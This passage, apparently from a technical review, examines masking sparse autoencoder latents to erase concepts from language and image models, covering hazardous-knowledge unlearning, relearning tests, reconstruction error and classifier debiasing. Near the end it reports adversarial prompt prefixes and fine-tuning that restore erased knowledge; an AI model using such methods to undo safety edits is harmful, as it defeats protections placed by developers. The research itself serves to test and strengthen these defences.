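| Always correct before | RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Always correct before | Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

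In the first study, the two clamps did better than RMU on hazardous questions but lost more general knowledge. The comparison isn't quite even, because RMU was trained on Wikipedia text to preserve knowledge, while the clamps' latents were selected using harmless biology text. In the second study, the guardrails had a clear advantage with almost the same side effects.

Most of that advantage comes from deciding when to intervene. Muhamed and colleagues also clamped their latents wherever they fired, without checking the whole text first. Strong clamps still removed the biology answers, but accuracy on unrelated subjects fell. The latents were therefore good at recognising the topic, but that is little evidence that subtracting them would remove it. The model also keeps all of its knowledge when a text stays below the threshold.

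The guardrails worked less well against memorised text. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on news articles and then tried to make it forget some of those articles. The model's score for answering questions about them fell by 98.5 per cent, but its score for reproducing them word for word fell by only 44.2 per cent. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the knowledge may persist.

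Relearning tests give a better idea of how much an edited model still knows. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned edited models on a few paragraphs about the erased concept and then repeated the questions. The editing methods they tested included CRISP, which trains the model's weights to suppress selected SAE latents. The figures are averages over 18 concepts.

| Model | Method | Before erasure | After erasure | After relearning |
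|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CRISP | 73.3% | 32.9% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 73.3% | 43.4% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CRISP | 84.4% | 36.9% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 84.4% | 22.8% | 70% |

Llama recovered most of what either method had suppressed. Muhamed and colleagues ran a harsher test by fine-tuning on the WMDP-Bio questions themselves. RMU's protection disappeared quickly. Accuracy also rose with the guardrails added to the fine-tuned model, but more slowly.

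### When the SAE has no direction for the concept

Suslik and colleagues' own method, EMBER, edits token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. It uses matrix factorization to write each embedding as a weighted sum of shared directions, with each direction applying to only 1 per cent of the tokens. It then subtracts the terms related to the concept and keeps the rest, including the reconstruction error. This is the subtraction form of masking, but EMBER finds the directions differently and changes the embeddings permanently. It also often works better when it subtracts more than the estimated amount.

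They also tried the same task with directions from SAEs. Their H-score combines how much accuracy on the concept fell with how well the model kept its knowledge of similar topics, its general knowledge and its writing quality. The score is a harmonic mean, so one poor result lowers it sharply.

| Model and SAE | Concepts compared | SAE directions | EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE trained on the embeddings | 8 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
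| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE trained on the embeddings | 7 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B, existing SAE for the residual stream | 4 | 0.283 | 0.678 |

Suslik and colleagues attribute the gap to the SAE directions capturing only part of what ties each token to the concept. The number of edited tokens does not explain it. In Gemma, edits based on the SAE trained on embeddings changed 54 tokens, against 60 for EMBER, while edits based on the existing SAE changed 223 tokens but erased the least. The encoder is also unlikely to have caused the gap by underestimating the concept, because the SAE-based edit removed each embedding's component along the chosen directions instead of subtracting latent values.

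The existing SAE had usable latents for only four of the eight concepts. For Harry Potter, EMBER found a direction shared by names such as Hogwarts and Dumbledore, while the SAE had latents only for themes such as magic and witchcraft. In Llama, the SAE trained on embeddings had three or four latents for Harry Potter, but removing them did not change accuracy at any strength.

Embeddings are a difficult case for SAEs, however. The fixed vocabulary gives an SAE trained on them far fewer examples than the millions of activations SAEs normally learn from. The existing SAE was trained on plenty of data, but that data came from the residual stream. The gap might therefore be smaller when masking at a layer where the SAE has been suitably trained.

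### Do larger SAEs help?

A wider SAE has more latents available for narrow concepts. In Suslik and colleagues' test, an SAE four times as wide yielded three to five times as many candidate latents in Llama but did not erase more of the concept. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) studied the effect of SAE width with running activations and got mixed results in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*.

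One study fine-tuned four small models on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles, so that the source of the models' knowledge about those authors was known exactly. It then trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on the models' layers and tried to remove knowledge of one author at a time. The hook used the replacement form and weakened the 50 to 500 latents that fired more strongly on that author than on others. It cut the highest-ranked latent to about 2 per cent of its value and lower-ranked ones by less.

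Their selectivity score is the rise in loss on the target author divided by the rise on retained authors. The table also gives the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Each cell compares the smallest SAE with the largest.

| Model | Selectivity | Perplexity rise, target author | Perplexity rise, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 → 2.03 | 94.3 → 18.3 | 42.1 → 10.3 |
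| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 → 3.48 | 17.5 → 3.4 | 7.0 → 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 → 5.52 | 20.6 → 108.7 | 12.7 → 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 → 6.06 | 8.2 → 132.7 | 3.0 → 23.8 |

Selectivity rose clearly in the two largest models and fell slightly in the smallest. But higher selectivity doesn't mean that masking removes more of the knowledge or does less damage. In GPT-2 Medium, the wider SAE was more selective but barely affected the target author. In Llama, the wider SAE suppressed the target far more but also did about eight times as much damage to retained authors.

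Hatua and colleagues attribute the gains to cleaner separation between latents. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap between the relevant latents active on the target author and those active on retained authors fell from 0.90 to 0.47, where 1 means the two sets are identical. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap rose to almost 1. No layer was consistently best.

The results could have other explanations. The comparison is with the original model, so the SAE's reconstruction error raises both losses and pulls their ratio towards 1. A wider SAE that reconstructs better would therefore look more selective even if its latents were no cleaner. In the GPT-2 models, the researchers also weakened the sparsity penalty as the SAE grew, so width was not the only thing that changed.

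Extra width may help large masks and hurt small ones, which would reconcile these results with Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider SAEs have more absorption. A mask of up to 500 latents probably includes many of the specific latents that have absorbed the concept, but a mask of one or two would miss them.

### Training the SAE to find the target

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that ordinary training gives an SAE little reason to learn a narrow concept at all. They treat an activation as a sum of uncorrelated components. If Eⱼ is the average squared length of component j, which they call its energy, and Cⱼ is the share of that energy the SAE captures, then the reconstruction loss is

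L = Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

Capturing a little more of a high-energy component can reduce the loss more than capturing all of a low-energy one. In one layer of a small Qwen model, the three strongest directions of the background text had about 329 times the energy of the three strongest directions left in the target text after removing the background. At that ratio, capturing another 1 per cent of the background energy reduces the loss more than three times as much as capturing all of the target energy.

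SCALPEL adds a contrastive term to the SAE's training loss. It uses many paraphrases of the text about each TOFU author. The contrastive term makes the codes for the same author more alike and less like the codes for retained authors and Wikipedia text. One block of latents learns what all the texts share, and another learns what is specific to each target. Only latents from the second block can enter the mask.

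The edit is the subtraction form with an adjustable strength, where 1 is ordinary masking. Zehavi and colleagues measure each latent's selectivity by dividing its average activity on the target by its average on the background. For the five best latents per author, this ratio averaged 1.9 in an ordinary SAE, 4.0 in one with the contrastive term and 24.5 in SCALPEL.

This carried over to the model's behaviour. In three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using an ordinary SAE to lower the probability of the target answers substantially damaged other abilities. SCALPEL preserved much more of them at the same level of forgetting and was competitive with RMU and with Gradient Difference, another fine-tuning method. The comparison suggests that poorly chosen directions limited the earlier attempts on narrow targets more than subtraction itself did.

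However, SCALPEL requires the target to be included in the SAE's training. An ordinary SAE can serve many removal requests, but SCALPEL learns latents for the authors it is given, so a request to forget someone else would probably require more training. Zehavi and colleagues have not yet tested the method on larger models or on real documents.

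## What is lost when a reconstruction replaces the activation?

A replacement hook can harm a model even when it masks nothing. The control run described earlier, in which the hook decodes the full, unmasked code, splits the total damage into two parts, where L is the model's loss in each run:

L(masked) − L(unedited) = [L(reconstructed) − L(unedited)] + [L(masked) − L(reconstructed)]

The first bracket is the loss added by passing the activation through the SAE, and the second is the loss added by the mask. Suppose the loss is 2.5 in the unedited run, 2.8 with the full reconstruction and 2.85 with the mask. Anyone who compares only the first run with the last would attribute the whole rise of 0.35 to the mask, which caused only 0.05 of it. In the subtraction form, the first bracket is always zero.

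### How researchers measure the damage

The cheapest measure is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A researcher can compute it without running the rest of the model, but it counts every direction equally, whether or not later layers use it. As *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, squared error does not measure whether a given property can still be predicted from the reconstruction. If a concept contributes little variance, the SAE can drop it and still score well. The paper therefore fits linear readouts on the original activations and again on the reconstructions, and compares their predictions. Good agreement doesn't guarantee that the model itself copes with the reconstruction, since its later layers keep their old weights.

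A more direct test is to put the reconstruction into the model and measure the rise in next-token loss. Many papers convert this rise into a percentage called "loss recovered", which compares the reconstruction with a crude ablation, such as setting the whole activation to zero:

loss recovered = [L(ablated) − L(reconstructed)] / [L(ablated) − L(unedited)]

The percentage can look excellent because the ablation is so destructive. If the unedited loss is 2.5 and the ablated loss is 12.5, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.8 recovers 97 per cent. Yet the 0.3 rise in loss increases perplexity by 35 per cent, a serious drop in quality for a language model. The same reconstruction would score lower against a milder ablation, so percentages are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

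Next-token loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives that token a probability of 0.5 and a sensible alternative 0.4. If the reconstruction moves the 0.4 to a nonsensical token, the loss at that position doesn't change. The KL divergence between the original and edited predictions reflects the change because it compares the probabilities of all tokens.

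### When one direction dominates the score

Variance explained is especially misleading in models with massive activations, extreme values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens. These values draw attention to their tokens and help the model work normally. They also spread the activations out along one direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that this direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

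If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share splits as follows:

unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the reported figure understates the error elsewhere by a factor of 1/(1 − w). With w = 0.99, an SAE that misses half of the remaining variance still explains 99.5 per cent of the total. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, whose SAEs missed only 0.04 per cent of the variance overall but 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. SAEs for DINOv2, an image model, missed 1.3 per cent overall and 34.3 per cent outside the dominant direction.

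The size of this understatement in published SAEs depends mostly on how their makers prepared the data. It is typically about twofold for Google's Gemma Scope 2 and almost a hundredfold for Qwen Scope when extreme activations stay in the test data. For several older sets, it is only 2 to 5 per cent. These include the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2, the model family used in many of the unlearning tests.

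Massive activations also increase the damage that masking does. TopK training doesn't penalise large latent values, so an SAE can build the dominant direction out of several latents that each have a perpendicular component, as long as those components cancel. Take two latents with the value 5 and the decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Together they contribute (6, 0). Masking the first leaves (3, −4), which halves the dominant component and adds four units in a direction where the activation had no component. Both forms of masking have this effect.

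The paper tested which of the two changes raises the loss. For the 50 most important latents in each of four models, deleting only the sideways part reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average rise in loss. Such a latent could look essential to the model only because masking it breaks a cancellation.

The proposed repair removes the dominant component from each activation, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the exact component back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the degradation from passing activations through the SAE by up to 44 per cent. It is a compromise between the two forms of masking, because the hook copies one direction from the original activation and reconstructs the rest. Masking would not remove a concept that lay along the copied direction.

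### Is the error worse than random noise?

An SAE's error can change a model's predictions more than random noise of the same size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions changed GPT-2 small's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. SAEs tend to produce vectors that are too short, but this did not explain the gap, since shortening the original activation by the same amount had almost no effect.

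A fairer comparison removes much of this gap. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, but uniform random noise is spread evenly over all of them. If a model used only 100 of 1,000 dimensions, a random vector would on average have a tenth of its squared length in those 100, or about a third of its length. An SAE error of the same length confined to those dimensions would move the activation about three times as far within them as the random vector would.

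Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore compared SAE reconstructions with more realistic noise. They took the difference between two real activations from other texts, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. With uniform noise, they reproduced Gurnee's result. With the realistic noise, the average change in predictions was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions, and in layer 6 the two were nearly equal. The agreement varied considerably between layers, so the choice of noise doesn't fully explain Gurnee's result.

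The correction changes the comparison, but a reconstruction still disturbs GPT-2's predictions by the same amount. Lee and Heimersheim's result means that this disturbance is about what one should expect from an error of that size in directions the model uses.

Their experiments also show that a reconstruction's distance from the original activation is only loosely related to how much it changes the model's predictions. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output rather than the activation itself. Their reconstructions lie further from the original but change the predictions less, which would suit a replacement hook. However, they could give weaker control. When Lee and Heimersheim added single decoder directions to the activation, those from a purely end-to-end SAE affected the output least. This result may not carry over to masking, which removes active latents, because they added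 latents that were inactive in the text.

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction may also make the model more sensitive to further errors. Real activations usually sit on a plateau, where small changes barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from SAE latents lack these plateaus, even when their statistics resemble those of real ones. This evidence is indirect because the experiment tested artificial combinations of latents, not masked reconstructions.

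### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error follows from the activation in a simple way. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several language models and fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error. This splits the error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Bx + n

Bx is the part of the SAE's error that a linear map predicts from the activation x, and n is the rest. On activations not used for fitting, the map explained about half of the error vector, ranging from 15 to 72 per cent across SAEs. The size of the error was more predictable. A linear function of the activation explained over 90 per cent of its variation in the headline result, and 70 to 95 per cent across the SAEs tested.

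A missing latent can produce this pattern. In the earlier three-dimensional example, no latent covered the third coordinate, so the error there always equals that coordinate, which is a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues likewise infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. They also rule out simple shrinkage as the explanation. If the reconstructions were merely too short, the predicted error would point along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured value was about 0.5.

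Leaving out either part of the error hurts the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added only one part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A replacement hook therefore discards information that the model was using.

That information can include recognisable concepts. Engels and colleagues trained two new SAEs, one on each part of the error. A language model wrote a description of each new latent and then predicted from the description where the latent fires. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points better for latents from the linear part. This fits their view that the linear part contains more concepts that the original SAE has not yet learned, although the gap is modest.

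Larger SAEs reduce the problem but don't remove it. Most of the tokens they reconstruct poorly are also hard for smaller ones. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the non-linear part of the error stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew while L0 stayed fixed. Improving the encoder by using a slower search to choose the latents for each activation reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and left the non-linear part almost unchanged.

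### Several layers at once

More is lost when hooks replace the activation at several layers than at one. *ReSAE* measures this loss in two settings. In the first, every SAE receives the activation from an unedited run, so errors cannot spread between layers. In the second, the hooks act one after another during a single run, as they would in use.

In the second setting, replacing activations at four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B with ordinary SAE reconstructions raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37, depending on which layers were replaced. This multiplies perplexity by about 5 to 11. ReSAEs roughly halved the rise, to between 0.74 and 1.09, which still doubles or triples perplexity. They raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.06 in the first setting, so nearly all of their rise in the second came from the interaction between edits.

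These errors don't compound in the sense of each making the next worse. The study compares the joint damage with the sum of the damage from each layer alone:

interaction = (loss added by replacing all layers) − (sum of losses added by replacing each one)

For ordinary SAEs in Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, the interaction was strongly negative, so replacing four layers together did less harm than the sum of the harms from replacing each alone. A plausible reason is that SAEs at different layers lose much of the same information, which the model can lose only once. The combined harm is still large, but researchers can't estimate it by adding up single-layer results.

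ReSAEs also show that a reconstruction can explain less variance yet do less damage to the model. In Pythia, they explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (78 to 86 per cent against 82 to 90), but preserved the model's loss better at every level when each SAE received the unedited activation. When the hooks acted in sequence, ReSAEs did better only if the SAEs could use at least 160 latents per token, and ordinary SAEs did better with very few.

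ReSAEs reconstruct activations better than ordinary SAEs, but ordinary SAEs usually scored higher in a test that removes a spurious cue from a classifier while trying to keep the information for its real task. With 160 active latents and a mask spread over all four layers, ordinary SAEs scored 0.035 and ReSAEs scored −0.022 (higher is better).

### Keeping or discarding the error

Replacing the activation with the masked reconstruction removes any part of the concept that the SAE missed, but it also discards everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct. Subtracting only the masked latents' contribution from the original activation avoids this loss but leaves the missed part of the concept in place.

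Whether to keep the reconstruction error depends on whether it contains the concept. A researcher can test this by training a probe on the error alone. If the probe does no better than chance, keeping the error should leave little that a similar probe could detect. If the probe detects the concept easily, subtracting latents from the original activation will leave the concept detectable no matter which latents are chosen, because subtraction keeps the error.

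A hook could also replace the activation only at tokens where a chosen latent fires. If the chosen latents fire on 1 per cent of tokens, the hook discards the reconstruction error only at those tokens, although attention can carry the effects to other tokens. However, any trace of the concept too weak to activate a chosen latent stays in the activation.

### Damage in image generators

Like loss recovered, the usual benchmark scores for image generation can hide damage. UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark behind most of these results, covers 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. It counts a removal as successful when a classifier no longer recognises the target in an image whose prompt asks for it, so an image with a grey blob in place of the requested horse would pass.

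SAeUron did well by these scores. Cywiński and Deja removed the requested style from 96.8 per cent of images, and the classifiers still recognised other styles and the objects in about 98 per cent. The method was less successful with objects, which it removed from 84.2 per cent of images, and the style remained recognisable in only 76.8 per cent. Image quality seemed normal as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of two collections of images and is lower when they are more alike. SAeUron's FID of 61.4 was the fourth best of ten methods, whose scores ranged from 54 to 182.

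SAEmnesia ties each concept to a single latent during training. On objects, its removal and retention scores averaged 91.5 per cent, compared with 82.3 for SAeUron. Cassano and colleagues also report that it removed nine objects in succession with an accuracy 28.4 per cent higher than SAeUron's.

In *Look But Don't Touch* (June 2026), Cassano and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to flag generated images that had a large patch inconsistent with its surroundings or contained little but one colour. It flagged 2 per cent of the images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 model, 57 per cent of those from SAeUron and 49.8 per cent of those from SAEmnesia.

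At each method's median strength, about 28 per cent of the individual values in the edited activations fell outside the range seen in the unedited model. The activation vector had an abnormal length at 51.3 per cent of patches for SAeUron and 44.7 per cent for SAEmnesia. Lengths were typically around 100 before the edit, and some reached 1,000 after it.

Two other methods help identify the cause. G-SAE also trains its latents with labels, and the other method uses an SAE for SDXL Turbo, a faster image model. In both, the hook keeps the original activation and only adds a multiple of the concept's direction, whereas Cassano and colleagues class SAeUron and SAEmnesia as methods that overwrite the activation. The last two columns of the table show a repair that replaces whole patches.

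| Method | Object removed | Values outside normal range | Images with artifacts | Object removed, patches replaced | Artifacts, patches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 27.6% | 57.0% | 85.4% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 28.0% | 49.8% | 91.4% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% | 18.8% | 43.1% | 94.0% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 13.9% | 83.7% | 61.0% | 14.4% | 8.0% |

Both methods that keep the activation still produced artifacts in many images, so discarding the reconstruction error cannot fully explain them. The main cause is more likely the strength of the edit, because all four methods push the activation well past the point where the concept would be absent. In SDXL Turbo, the edit spoiled most images and still rarely removed the object. The formula printed for G-SAE and SDXL Turbo subtracts a negative multiple of the concept's direction, which would strengthen the concept.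 This is probably a sign error in the text, but it makes the SDXL Turbo result harder to interpret.

The artifact rates reflect the combined effect of negative scaling and, for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, reconstruction. They do not measure how many artifacts ordinary masking would cause, which would require one run with the unmasked SAE code and another with the concept latents set to zero.

People found artifacts more often than the vision-language model did. In the first of two human studies, 18 annotators examined 150 images. By majority vote, they found artifacts in 90.7 per cent of SAEmnesia's images and in none of the unedited ones. Qwen2-VL had flagged only 39.5 per cent of the same SAEmnesia images, so the automatic rates may be too low.

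### Replacing patches instead of editing them

The repair in the table uses the SAE only to find the object. It works as follows:

1. It marks every patch where a concept latent exceeds its average value.
2. It also marks the patches directly around these, because information about the object spreads into its surroundings.
3. It overwrites each marked patch with the activation of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same image and the same denoising step.

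The hook leaves every latent's value unchanged and passes nothing through the decoder. The next layer receives only vectors that the model produced, although some are now in the wrong place. The hook also has no strength parameter to tune.

Artifacts fell to 16.3 per cent for SAeUron and 15.5 per cent for SAEmnesia, while removal fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Recognition of styles rose from 74.1 to 86.6 per cent for SAeUron and from 88.5 to 98.0 per cent for SAEmnesia. With SAeUron, however, recognition of the other objects fell from 85.6 to 81.1 per cent. The second step is needed because, without the extra ring of patches, SAeUron's latents removed the object from only 49.1 per cent of images.

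The benefit varied widely by object. Artifacts in SAeUron's images fell from 98.0 to 3.9 per cent when the target was birds, but only from 56.9 to 52.9 per cent for dogs, and they stayed at 31.4 per cent for humans.

In the second human study, 26 annotators compared 47 pairs of images, one from SAEmnesia and one with replaced patches. They preferred the image with replaced patches in 885 of 1,183 judgments and the SAEmnesia image in 42. Most of the remaining 256 were ties in which both images looked bad, so the images with replaced patches were clearly better but often still poor.

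Replacing patches does not make removal more secure. An attacker can search for a short string of tokens that brings the object back when placed before the prompt. Cywiński and Deja found that such attacks barely affected SAeUron, but in the later study's test on objects, they reduced its removal rate from 83.7 to 34.2 per cent without replaced patches and from 84.6 to 28.3 per cent with them. SAEmnesia's removal rate under attack was 57.5 per cent without replaced patches and 56.2 per cent with them.

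### Redirecting a concept to an empty prompt

Another way to give the model a normal activation is to substitute the one it would compute from an empty prompt. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) does this with a transcoder, which has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE but is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer, whereas an SAE only reconstructs an activation that the model has already computed.

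Their method, BLOCK, replaces the small layer that passes the encoded prompt to the image generator. To remove "Van Gogh", it finds all the latents that fire on the tokens of that name. It pairs each with a latent that fires on the empty token and changes the first latent's decoder direction to

new dᵢ = (eⱼ / zᵢ) dⱼ

Here zᵢ is the concept latent's value on the name, eⱼ is its partner's value on the empty token, and dⱼ is the partner's decoder direction. When the name appears, latent i contributes zᵢ(eⱼ/zᵢ)dⱼ = eⱼdⱼ, the same as its partner's contribution on the empty token. Summing these contributions over all pairs therefore gives the name the same output as the empty token.

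Suppose the name activates two latents with values 4 and 2, and the empty token activates two others with values 1 and 3, whose decoder directions are a and b. The name's latents are given the new decoder directions 0.25a and 1.5b, so the name now produces 4 × 0.25a + 2 × 1.5b = a + 3b, the same as the empty token. If another prompt gives the first latent a value of 2 instead of 4, the result is 0.5a + 3b, which only roughly matches the empty token. Ordinary masking would leave only the decoder's bias, a vector that the image generator may never have received in training.

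The edit redirects every latent that fires on the name, including those the name shares with other words. In practice, the side effects on other objects were modest. After BLOCK removed one object, a classifier still recognised the others in 93.0 per cent of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 96.6 per cent from Flux, two recent diffusion models. BLOCK removed the target object from 68.0 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images and 93.2 per cent of Flux images. UCE, a rival method that edits the weights directly, removed the target from 84.5 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images but damaged the other objects more.

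The classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8 per cent of images from the unedited Flux, so an unedited model would score about 68 per cent for style removal. BLOCK scored 88.6 per cent, which is a real improvement. The two rival methods scored 66.5 and 67.4 per cent, no better than the unedited model.

Because the edit is part of the model's weights, a user can't switch it off like a hook, though anyone with a copy of the original layer could put it back. The transcoder also has to approximate that layer for every prompt, so it introduces its own reconstruction error, and there is no stored error to add back. Kumar and colleagues report a slightly better FID than the rival methods on three of four models. But they exclude images whose prompts name the removed concept, which are the images where SAeUron and SAEmnesia produced artifacts.

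## What happens to other attributes?

Masking latents to remove one concept often disturbs others. A masked latent may respond to several concepts, represent a different concept that tends to occur alongside the target, or be necessary for writing fluent text on any subject.

### Sources of collateral damage

Concepts often share latents. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) listed the 80 latents with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, roughly 18 per cent of the listed latents appeared on all four lists. The figure was about 38 per cent for the model's own neurons, which here means the individual entries of the activation.

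The amount of sharing depends on the concepts. In the 2026 version of the paper, Fereidouni and colleagues used a different cutoff and also tested an SAE with about 65,000 latents. In that SAE, parts of speech shared 13 to 17 per cent of their top latents, while 14 categories of encyclopedia article shared about 1 per cent. The second figure is lower partly because a latent had to appear on the lists for all 14 categories to count as shared, compared with four lists for parts of speech.

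The mask can also include latents that don't carry the target concept at all. For example, suppose a dataset has 100 biographies of nurses, 90 of them about women, and 100 of professors, 10 of them about women. A latent that fires at 2 on every nurse and never on a professor averages 1.8 on women and 0.2 on men, a gap of 1.6. A real gender latent that fires at 1 on every woman and never on a man has a gap of only 1. A score that compares averages would rank the nurse latent first, and masking it would delete information about profession. A similar error may have contributed to the loss of hair-colour accuracy on CelebA.

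Masking general-purpose latents damages fluency. The score used to choose latents is likely to select these if it doesn't compare text containing the target concept with other text.

### Repairing a biased classifier

The easiest use of masking is removing a spurious cue from a classifier. The classifier only has to stop relying on the cue, the researcher knows which attribute to preserve, and the model doesn't have to generate text.

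Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed SHIFT for the hardest version of this task, in which the cue predicts the label perfectly in the training data. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so no statistic computed from this data could show whether the classifier had learned profession or gender. SHIFT uses a person's judgement instead:

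1. It estimates from gradients how much zeroing each latent would change the classifier's loss, and keeps the latents with the largest effects. Here it kept 67 latents, drawn from SAEs throughout the model.
2. A person inspects the texts that activate each latent and the words it promotes, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, such as latents that promote female-associated language.
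3. The hook sets those latents to zero. The method treats the reconstruction error as part of the model's computation and leaves it in place, so this is the subtraction form.
4. Optionally, the researcher trains the classifier further on the same biased data.

Marks and colleagues tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer would be right if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman", so 50 per cent is ideal.

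| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

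The table also allows an estimate of the side effects. For people who fit the pattern in the training data, the correct profession and the correct gender give the same answer. For the others, a classifier that gets the profession right gets the gender wrong. If q is the accuracy on people who fit the pattern and p is the profession accuracy on those who don't, then

profession accuracy = (q + p) / 2

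gender accuracy = (q + 1 − p) / 2

SHIFT lowered q from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent, a loss of about 7 percentage points among people who fit the pattern. Some loss was unavoidable, because gender had been a reliable clue for them. SHIFT also raised p from 24.5 to 84.5 per cent, a gain of 60 points among people who don't fit the pattern.

Low gender accuracy shows only that the classifier stopped using gender, and a new probe might still be able to predict gender from the activations. However, the further training suggests that little gender information remained easy to read. It used data in which gender predicts the label perfectly, so the classifier could have learned gender again, but gender accuracy fell slightly. This evidence is indirect, since a classifier that already fits its training data well may not learn new cues even when they are available.

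Human judgement did as well overall as choosing latents with balanced labels, and better for the worst group. Marks and colleagues could not apply SHIFT to neurons because they found almost none interpretable. The neurons in the table were chosen with labels that SHIFT doesn't need, and still gave a much smaller improvement. The hook set these neurons to their mean instead of zero. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further improvement from SAEs specialised for rare concepts, although the latents were chosen with balanced labels instead of human judgement.

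### Two automatic scores

In their 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing SAEs, called spurious correlation removal (SCR):

SCR = (A_masked − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

A_biased is the biased classifier's accuracy on the wanted attribute, A_masked is its accuracy after masking, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that attribute. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that masking raises accuracy to A_ideal. The SHIFT result without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

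The study chose latents by attribution score in two ways. The first scored latents using the biased probe, then had a language model discard those related to the wanted attribute. The second scored them using a probe trained on the spurious cue and needed no language model.

SCR needs data in which two attributes go together. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works on any dataset with several classes. It trains one probe per class, masks the latents chosen for class i and measures how much each probe's accuracy drops:

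TPP = average of (Aᵢ − Aᵢᵢ) − average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

Here Aⱼ is the accuracy of the probe for class j before masking, and Aᵢⱼ is its accuracy after masking the latents for class i. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make good results negative.) For example, masking the "dentist" latents might lower the dentist probe's accuracy from 95 to 65 per cent and the other probes' accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent. If masking each of the other classes had the same effect on its own probe and the others, TPP would be 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. A mask that lowered every probe's accuracy by 30 points would score 0.

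Karvonen and colleagues masked up to 50 latents in SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly beat ReLU ones on both SCR and TPP. On SCR, they did best with 20 to 100 latents active per token. The best number for TPP was different, although the two scores are meant to measure similar things.

They also repeated Marks and colleagues' experiment on professors and nurses. Masking latents in 16 ReLU SAEs across the model raised profession accuracy from 59 to 88 per cent. Using only the SAE for the word embeddings gave 86 per cent, probably because most of the gender cue comes directly from words such as "she". A single TopK SAE in a later layer gave 90 per cent, so one better SAE can be as effective as many weaker ones.

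In Gemma 2 2B, the probes trained on the biased biographies relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues masked the profession latents and measured how much gender classification improved. With the best SAE for professors and nurses, gender accuracy rose from 64 to 83 per cent while profession accuracy fell from 86 to 65 per cent. The Gemma scores therefore measure how well an SAE separates the two attributes but do not demonstrate debiasing.

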